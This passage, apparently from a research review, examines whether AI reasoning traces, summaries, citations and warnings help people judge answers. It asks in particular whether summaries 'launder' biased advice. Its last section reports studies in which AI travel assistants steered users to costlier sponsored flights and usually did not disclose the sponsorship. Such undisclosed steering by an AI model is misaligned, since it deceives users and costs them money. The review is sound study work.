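Under social pressure, the client trusts the broker less but still buys because the broker is sitting across the desk. The same client might well refuse by email. This pressure depends on an adviser who will learn of the refusal and might mind it, so it is doubtful that a machine exerts it in the same way. *Insinuation Anxiety* predicts that the advisee's wish to help the adviser matters most where everyone assumes that advisers look after themselves, as in used-car sales. Fear of signalling distrust should matter more with a doctor or a friend, who is supposed to put the advisee first.

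A client who takes the disclosure as a sign of expertise assumes that the fund company thinks highly of the broker, and so buys with more confidence. Letting the client decide alone would not change this. The effect is most likely when the disclosure is one detail among many and the conflict of interest suggests special knowledge. Asking the client to think about how a commission might affect the advice should weaken it.

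The evidence that disclosure makes people follow advice by signalling honesty is weaker. Some patients in the Boston and Los Angeles letter trial reported more trust after a disclosure, though McCartney and colleagues question whether that is a good outcome, given that the advice may still be biased. But die-roll advisers who disclosed didn't seem more honest to their advisees. When Sah and Feiler made the disclosure sound voluntary ("I would like you to know"), the share of clients who wanted a new adviser still rose from 27% to 50%. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, patients trusted doctors more when the doctors truthfully said they had nothing to gain, but they were no more likely to follow the doctors' recommendation.

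Advice is more convincing when the adviser visibly gives something up by offering it, as when a broker recommends a fund that pays no commission, especially if the client knows that the firm sets the commissions. That recommendation isn't biased towards the broker's own gain, so following it doesn't expose the client to harm from that bias. But the broker could later use the client's trust to sell something that does pay a commission. Sah and Feiler raise the possibility that an adviser might knowingly recommend a worse option to look selfless, but they think this is unlikely to work and did not test it.

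## Do people judge AI answers better when they see the reasoning?

Seeing an AI's reasoning tends to make people trust its answers more, but there is little evidence that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the best comparison of summaries with answers alone, people who saw summaries trusted the assistant and enjoyed using it more, but did not solve more problems. Explanations that only argue for an answer can also lead people to accept more wrong answers. There is too little evidence to say whether reasoning traces and their summaries have the same effect.

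In the experiments on human advisers, someone admitted to a conflict of interest or a bias. In the experiments in this section, people see an ordinary account of how the AI reached its answer, with no such admission. Most users see the same kind of account, because traces often leave out whatever biased the answer.

### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues, who defined false trust, wanted to test people who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were right, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgment.

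The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer only;
- the answer and DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer and a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 250 words;
- the answer and an argument that it was right, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards;
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, also by DeepSeek-V3.

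| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The last column averages the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected. The paper's own accuracy figures differ from these averages by up to 1.3 points.

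Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact arguments persuade people without informing them, because both raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer (54.0% and 54.2%), but accepted right answers nearly 15 percentage points more often, as they should if the explanation is informative. After-the-fact arguments fit the conclusion better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, though they raised acceptance of right answers much more.

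False trust was highest with the answer alone, although the researchers also write that traces and after-the-fact arguments significantly increased it by comparison. They acknowledge the higher figure for the answer alone in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But all five groups had limited knowledge, so the explanations probably account for the lower false trust in the other four. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though by smaller margins than the arguments for and against, which the paper describes as the only format to do both.

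All of these differences could be chance, however. Each group of 25 people judged four wrong answers apiece, so about 100 judgments lie behind each figure for wrong answers. For a rate near 50%, that gives:

standard error of one rate ≈ √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 5 points

standard error of a difference between two rates ≈ √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

The experiment doesn't show that traces or summaries mislead people, and it doesn't firmly show that they help. By the usual standard, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 14 points here. In accepting wrong answers, the largest gap between any group and the answer-only group was 7.3 points. The trace's effect on right answers was 14.6 points, barely above that threshold, and the threshold is itself lenient because four judgments by the same person are not independent. On correct judgments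 overall, the best groups beat the answer-only group by about 7 points, which is less than twice the standard error of about 5.

### People who half-know the subject

Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might solve the problem given time, or couldn't solve it. These are the shares of correct judgments in each case:

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it given time | Couldn't solve it |
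|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When people partly knew the material, the summary was the worst of the four explanations. With it, they judged answers little better than chance, but still slightly better than with no explanation. Their false trust was 44.9% with the summary, 41.3% with the full trace and 35.7% with arguments for and against.

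This would matter if it held up, because people choosing a mortgage or a phone usually have only partial knowledge of the subject. One possible reason is that summaries leave out checks that a half-informed reader could follow. In the paper's sample problem, an integral, the model uses a symmetry rule. The full trace includes a check of whether the rule always holds, followed by a derivation, while the summary just applies the rule. A reader who vaguely remembers the rule could use the derivation to decide whether to believe the answer, but can't do that with the summary. Still, these subgroups contain fewer judgments than the full groups, so a ten-point gap between summary and trace could easily be noise.

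### A justification can pass for a record

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the arguments in favour, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces.

The arguments in favour came from a model that was given only the question and the answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. They contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached the answer, yet people found them the most helpful for understanding how it had. Some participants may have thought they were being asked about understanding the solution, which a tidy argument does make easier. Even so, the result suggests that readers have trouble distinguishing a record of reasoning from a justification written afterwards, and laundering depends on that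 confusion.

When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they had judged the answer to be right 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they had judged the answer to be right only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they already agreed with its conclusion. These figures therefore don't establish that helpful-looking traces mislead people.

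### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations can increase overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw every type of response, so the researchers could compare reactions within the same person and remove much of the noise from some people being more trusting than others.

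Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. The explanations in this study were supporting details of the kind chatbots usually give, and were not presented as accounts of how the model had reached its answers. They most resemble the one-sided argument in the exam study, where acceptance of wrong answers also rose, but by too little to rule out chance.

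People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. These contradictions occurred naturally in real chatbot output, which makes them realistic, but the three questions might also have differed from the other nine in some other way.

A trace often includes doubts, false starts and changes of direction. If contradictions help readers, a summary could do harm by removing them. Palod and colleagues told their summarising model to be very concise and clear and to highlight key events and outcomes, so it could easily have left out abandoned doubts. Neither study tested whether people would accept fewer wrong answers if the summary kept the doubts.

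Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This could be harmful when the advice is biased. Someone who gets only the name of a hotel may ask why the assistant chose it or whether anything cheaper is nearby, and the second question could expose the bias. If the assistant also gives a neat explanation, they might not ask either question.

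### Summaries that raise trust without raising scores

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of the summaries that commercial assistants display. The researchers gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admissions test. Participants had to consult an AI assistant in a chat window at least once per problem before answering. The researchers chose problems on which the assistant was right exactly half the time.

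One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full reasoning trace before each answer.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
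| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Time to complete the study, in minutes | 43 | 59 | 51 |

The summary had no detectable effect on scores, although the researchers had predicted that it would improve them. With 376 people in these two groups, the margin of error is about 0.3 problems, so a true benefit of more than a quarter of a problem is unlikely. But people who saw the summary trusted the assistant more, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and enjoyed using it considerably more.

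The summaries didn't help people recognise their own mistakes either. Both groups thought they had solved about two more problems than they had. On a 100-point scale, people were about six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap was almost the same with and without summaries. The summary group also took 16 minutes longer, but they spent part of that time answering extra questions about the reasoning after each problem.

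People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, a statistically significant difference. However, OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's trace, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The models scored the same on the ten problems, but one may have written more confusing or more persuasive text. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the assistant's answer after the trace appeared. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this probably didn't cause the lower scores, because it should have encouraged people to think for themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button.

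Participants also described how they had used the assistant. In the summary group, 27.5% had mostly taken its answers, compared with 35.3% in the full-trace group. Another 28.6% of the summary group and 20.8% of the full-trace group had worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. This gives people an answer of their own to check a biased recommendation against, but most people in both groups did not describe doing this. A few in the full-trace group found the text so long or confusing that they asked the assistant to shorten it.

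In this study, the summary was always on the screen. Users of commercial assistants often have to open it, so the extra trust and the extra reading time are probably smaller in everyday use.

### When users know something the AI doesn't

Users often know things that an assistant doesn't, for example from having stayed in the hotel it recommends. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

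The 752 participants played hiring managers. Each applicant had ratings from 1 to 5, and a formula determined whether hiring the applicant was correct. For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The AI never saw this rating, and the researchers told participants so. Participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned $0.075 for each correct decision.

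One group saw no reasoning, only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw reasoning adapted from the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, either an extensive version with three lines of argument or a brief version with only the first.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
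| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group overrode the AI more often once they had information it lacked. But people who saw reasoning adjusted less and gained less accuracy from the extra rating, and both differences were statistically significant. Brief reasoning raised agreement with the AI about as much as extensive reasoning did.

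Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether reasoning interferes with discounting. Participants knew that the advice had a specific flaw, and they could work out that the AI would overrate applicants who were a poor fit and underrate those who were a good fit. Learning of the flaw reduced their agreement with the AI by 11.5 points when they saw no reasoning and by about 9 when they did. Seeing the reasoning therefore weakened the correction by between a fifth and a quarter, even though nothing in the reasoning could have made up for the missing rating.

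The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks. Chen, Gao and Liang report that seeing the reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. The gain in the last row measures improvement from the first half to the second, so people who start better show a smaller gain even if they finish just as well. The task was also artificial, with numbers instead of real impressions of candidates. A manager who has sat through a bad interview may be harder to persuade to overlook it than a participant who sees a score of 2 out of 5.

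### Do some formats work better?

The studies above mostly compare reasoning with no reasoning. Others test whether a different layout makes reasoning easier to check. People often prefer layouts that don't help them.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting GPT-5's answers to arithmetic, factual and logic questions. Their 50 participants came from classes at the researchers' university. In the error-checking part of the study, each person saw one problem in all six formats. The final answer was always right, but the researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning.

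| Format | Chosen as favourite | Saw an error in sound reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
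| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

People most often preferred the format that gave a plan and then its execution, but they located errors far more reliably in plain text. They thought a series of smaller problems was best for locating errors, although this format produced the most false alarms.

The false alarms are weak evidence. Fifty people each judged one example per format, so a rate of 7.7% fits two false alarms in 26 sound examples and 20.8% fits five in 24, a difference of perhaps only three people. Similarly, only 13 people preferred the plan, against 11 who preferred plain text. The gap between those two formats in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is too large to dismiss in the same way.

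In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to design reasoning that users could check. Each step listed its goal, assumptions and result, and users could click to see which earlier steps it relied on. Eighty people checked four solutions to maths word problems, and two of the solutions contained genuine mistakes by the model. Those who had the new format rated it more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people with the ordinary text, a difference that was not significant.

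More discouragingly, only 13 of the 37 people in Schröppel's study who saw the new format ever recognised a mistake in the model's first answer, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary text. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the design's benefits, since the structured solutions were about three times as long.

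More interactive designs may help people judge answers better, at least where each step of the reasoning is either right or wrong. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 people checked solutions to maths problems. They did significantly better and were slightly faster with three interactive formats than with ordinary step-by-step text. The fastest format, which displayed the reasoning as a graph, took people 57.9 seconds on average, compared with 64.7 seconds for the ordinary text.

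The timing of the reasoning may matter less than how confident it sounds. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions. People accepted 89% of the answers when the reasoning appeared at once, 95% when it appeared after a delay, and 88% when it appeared only if they clicked a button. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 22 or 23 people per group, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

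The researchers also varied a single sentence at the end of the reasoning. People accepted 96% of the answers when it expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. The sentence was unrelated to whether the answer was right. In Sun and colleagues' example, the answer is correct in every version (Miami is not on the West Coast), so anyone put off by the doubtful wording rejected a correct answer. A model's stated confidence can help users only if it matches how often the model is right.

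### Mistaken answers are not biased answers

These experiments all test whether people can detect mistakes, not bias. A wrong answer to an exam problem usually comes with a false step that a careful reader could find. A biased recommendation may have no false step, because the reasons given for choosing a sponsored hotel, such as its central location and good reviews, can all be true.

The benefits of visible reasoning are therefore less likely than its drawbacks to carry over to biased advice. People rejected more wrong answers when an explanation contradicted itself, and plain text made planted errors easy to find. Both benefits depend on a visible error in the text, but the rise in trust does not. In the logic study, people trusted the assistant more when they saw summaries, even though half of its answers were wrong.

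The experiments also gave people unusual reasons to be careful. Participants in the exam study knew they had to judge whether each answer was right, and they lost money when they judged wrongly. Someone looking for a hotel for a weekend away isn't told to check the recommendation, and may never wonder whether it is biased.

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes a study in progress that will compare ordinary chat, raw reasoning and a workspace in which users can revise earlier assumptions. The researchers plan to count separately how often users accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, but this study too concerns correct and incorrect advice.

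To run the same kind of test on biased advice, researchers would need another standard for a good answer. They could borrow the cue test and treat a recommendation as biased if removing the sponsor's name from the model's instructions changes it. They could then show people the sponsored recommendation with and without its reasoning summary, and count how many would follow it in each case.

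## Can people tell when the displayed reasoning is flawed or misleading?

People catch most contradictions and invented details in displayed reasoning, but they miss most omissions, and an omission may be enough to make a biased recommendation look sound. An explanation can also make a false claim more convincing than it would be alone. No experiment has yet tested whether reasoning summaries make biased advice more convincing, though studies of news headlines and loan decisions make it plausible.

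### Errors that readers catch and miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one example each of an AI model making a moral judgment. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a situation, the model's verdict on whether it was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some people saw sound reasoning. For the rest, the researchers had planted one of three errors:

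- an omission, which skips a premise or step that the conclusion needs;
- a contradiction between two parts of the reasoning;
- an invented detail that appears in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
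|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some of the people who reported an error would have reported one anyway, as 15.5% did with sound reasoning. If d is the share who really notice the error and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

share reporting an error = d + (1 − d) × f

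With f at 15.5%, d is about 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details. These figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error.

Trust was more closely related to agreement with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82) than to spotting an error (−0.45). People answered the agreement and trust questions one after the other on similar scales, which may have inflated the first figure. The direction of cause is also unclear, since someone who dislikes a verdict may look harder for a mistake. But people who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23), while those who reported the error trusted it much less (1.99). Missed errors are a particular worry when a model tells users what they already believe, because they have little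 reason to look for a flaw.

Confident wording made people slightly less likely to report errors (40.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording), but it did not change their trust.

AI checkers had trouble with omissions too. With a general prompt, a model caught 31% of them. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound examples.

### Which steps influenced the result?

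A reader who finds no error may still misjudge which parts of a trace mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the removed one had influenced it. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, trying to pick the influential sentence from four options each time.

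In one problem, about a man called James who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" influenced the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Another earlier sentence restates the length of the sprints and is an obvious choice for the influential one, but removing it made no difference.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. None of them reached 50%, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and a worse-than-guessing 20.9% for Qwen3.

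People could have followed the arguments and still received these scores. A model that loses a restated fact can still read it in the original problem, so a sentence that looks essential may have no effect. The test also counts a change when the model takes the same steps in a different order. But a user who wants to know why an assistant chose a hotel faces a similar difficulty, because the sentence that looks like the reason may not have affected the choice.

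### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that argue for something untrue. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half of these verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw a reason for it, written by GPT-3, an early language model.

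A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a supporting explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it may make deceptive explanations look more persuasive than they are, because someone who has already rated a true headline as true can't raise that rating much when an honest explanation agrees.

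Readers had some protection against false headlines when the reasoning was illogical: their belief was 0.35 points lower when the stated reason didn't support the verdict than when it did. They had no significant protection for true headlines. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably harder to mislead, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable were slightly easier to persuade of false headlines.

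An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also used trivia, and one of its printed examples has its labels reversed. "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true and an explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The 2025 results cover only headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

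People recognise a false explanation more easily beside a better one, but an assistant's user normally sees one answer with one summary. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. The assistant's suggestions came with various kinds of explanation, some of them deliberately false. When people rated each response separately, they trusted the assistant about equally whatever the explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they put the false explanations lower. The study used older models and an imagined task, but Loewenstein and colleagues found something similar with human advisers. People discounted biased advice more when they could compare it with unbiased advice.

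### Citations that support nothing

Like reasons, citations suggest that an answer has support, whether or not anyone checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

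Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence is weak. In their main analysis, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, for a net gain of only about 0.13. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. A safer conclusion is that irrelevant sources did little to reduce trust in the chatbot.

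Participants seldom checked citations, which they could do by hovering over one to see its web address. About 42% of those who received citations did so at least once, but they checked only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). Participants had less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of existing doubt, so the result doesn't show that checking reduced trust. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in answers without citations.

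Sources may matter less for advice than for facts. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that naming sources raised trust for factual or technical questions, but people largely ignored them for subjective ones. People also didn't always place more trust in the better of two responses.

### Why a biased answer is harder to catch than a wrong one

When every stated reason is true, as can happen with a sponsored hotel, the bias lies in which reasons the model selected.

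Suppose someone asks a travel assistant for a good-value hotel near the station for two nights. The assistant's operator has a deal with the Ridgeway Hotel. These are the facts for the two best candidates:

| | Ridgeway Hotel | Station Inn |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from the station | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Guest rating | 8.6 out of 10 | 8.6 out of 10 |
| Free cancellation | Yes | Yes |
| Price per night | £140 | £110 |

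The assistant recommends the Ridgeway. Its summary mentions the short walk, the high rating and the free cancellation, but leaves out the Station Inn. A suspicious user who checked all three reasons on a booking site would find them accurate, become more confident in the recommendation, and pay £60 too much over two nights.

The stated reasons are good reasons to stay at the Ridgeway, but they are not reasons to choose it over the Station Inn. A comparison depends on differences:

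case for the Ridgeway over the Station Inn = Σ wᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ)

Here rᵢ and sᵢ are the two hotels' scores on feature i, wᵢ is how much the user cares about that feature, and Σ means the sum over all the features. The hotels score equally on each of the three stated reasons, so those differences are zero. They differ only on price, where the Station Inn scores better.

Park and colleagues' participants could see the picture and description, so they could work out what the reasoning had skipped. The hotel user doesn't have the list of candidates, so to discover the omission they would have to search for hotels themselves, which is the work they wanted the assistant to do. In the study, 39% of people reported an error when the reasoning contained an omission, and the rate among hotel users would probably be lower.

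Bias can be even harder to detect when the summary omits nothing. Suppose the Ridgeway also has a pool, and the summary lists the Station Inn as £30 cheaper but presents the pool as justifying the difference. Some travellers would agree. Someone could detect the bias only by comparing many recommendations and finding that pools were treated as worth £30 at sponsored hotels and nothing elsewhere. The paired loan applications described earlier revealed bias in this way, since the same debt counted differently for different applicants.

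### How far does this support laundering?

Two parts of the argument that visible reasoning disguises bias have reasonable support. Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and readers often miss what an explanation leaves out. But the headline study used false claims, and Park and colleagues planted errors in moral reasoning. Neither study gave people a biased recommendation with accurate reasons.

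In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) trained a loan-repayment model to be biased against women. One version used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, with women's colleges counting against the applicant. Participants saw the model's prediction while predicting whether each applicant would repay on time. Some also saw a chart of how much each detail about the applicant had contributed to the model's prediction.

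The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was listed, but not when university was a proxy for it. In both versions, people who saw the charts agreed more with the model's biased predictions. So noticing the bias didn't lead people to correct for it, as with the men who heard a surgeon admit to favouring surgery. The university version is close to laundering, because a detail that looks neutral hid the bias from the reader. But the charts accurately showed how the model worked, whereas a laundered summary would give reasons that didn't decide the answer.

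Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* that explanations that fail to reflect a model's biases can mislead experts into trusting it. Their work predates today's assistants, and the explanations were not summaries of a model's written reasoning. Even explanations meant to expose bias may not be enough. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations designed to highlight race bias in parole recommendations had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

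Based on this evidence, summaries probably do sometimes make biased advice look legitimate, especially when users can't see the alternatives. The evidence doesn't show how often this happens or how many more people follow the advice as a result.

### A direct test

Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same biased recommendations with a summary that discloses the bias, a summary that hides it behind accurate reasons, or no summary. In the hotel example, the first summary would give the operator's deal as the reason the Ridgeway came first, and the second would list only the walk, the rating and the cancellation policy.

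Each person should see only one kind of summary, as in Palod and colleagues' study, because anyone who compared them would easily notice the omission. The summaries should also match in length and tone, so that confident wording doesn't explain the result. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar way of separating answers from reasons, in which recommendations match people's stated preferences while the explanations vary in whether and how they mention sustainability.

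The test would also need cases where the sponsor's hotel is the best choice. Without them, a summary that made people reject every sponsored hotel would look like a success.

Studies should mainly measure what people choose, preferably with part of their study payment depending on the choice. Afterwards, researchers could ask participants whether they noticed a bias and towards which option, as the shopping study *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) did. They could also ask what the assistant would have recommended without the deal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a related prediction test, with AI models in place of human readers, and finds that about 7% of explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

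If F is the share of people who follow a biased recommendation, the two effects of interest are:

laundering = F(bias hidden) − F(no summary)

protection = F(no summary) − F(bias admitted)

The experiment would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, when about half of the people follow the advice, each group needs roughly:

n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

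That is 400 people per group for a difference of ten percentage points and 1,600 for five, with one biased recommendation per person.

The results would also indicate how often summaries have to reveal a bias to do more good than harm. Suppose 50% of people follow the biased recommendation without a summary, 60% with a summary that omits the bias, and 35% with one that reveals it. Laundering then adds 10 percentage points and protection removes 15. If summaries reveal a fraction q of biases, the two effects balance when 15q = 10(1 − q), so q = 0.4. With these invented numbers, summaries would have to reveal more than 40% of biases to reduce the number of people who follow biased advice.

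## Do labels and warnings protect people from a model that is steering them?

Labels and warnings can weaken a model's influence, but they don't remove it. In a large shopping experiment, more than half of participants chose a sponsored book even after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels on the screen. Short warnings before a political conversation worked better, although one vague notice had no detectable effect. Warnings can also make people less willing to accept accurate information.

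A label can disclose a model's bias even when the reasoning trace or its summary omits that bias. These experiments therefore test how people respond to a plain notice of bias, which most reasoning summaries don't include.

### Do models favour sponsors, and do they tell the user?

A mild request from the company that runs an assistant is often enough to bias its advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

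In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and in 65% of these cases, on average, they didn't disclose the sponsorship. These are the results for five of the newer models:

| | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored alternative without disclosing the sponsorship |
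|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor least often in the first test but almost never disclosed a sponsorship in the second. Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse. Newer versions have replaced these models and may behave differently.

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Most of the newer models gave the price of the sponsored flight, so users could usually have seen that it was a bad deal. But they often didn't know why the assistant had brought it up.

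Reasoning before answering didn't reliably reduce the rate of sponsored recommendations. It raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points on average when the user's job suggested wealth. The rate fell by 9 points when the job suggested a low income, but that drop could be chance.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and two older OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. Asking for a neutral comparison table first almost eliminated the problem. The disclosure figures are less certain because they depend on which model judges the replies. GPT-4o flagged 33% of the same 1,000 replies for undisclosed sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b flagged only 5%.

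Maier and colleagues at first had their judge read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning repeated the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosure, so the measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship was only 3%. When they corrected this mistake and showed the judge only the answer, the rate was about ten times higher or more. The sponsorship therefore often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, much as Young found with planted cues, although repeating a phrase is not an admission of bias.

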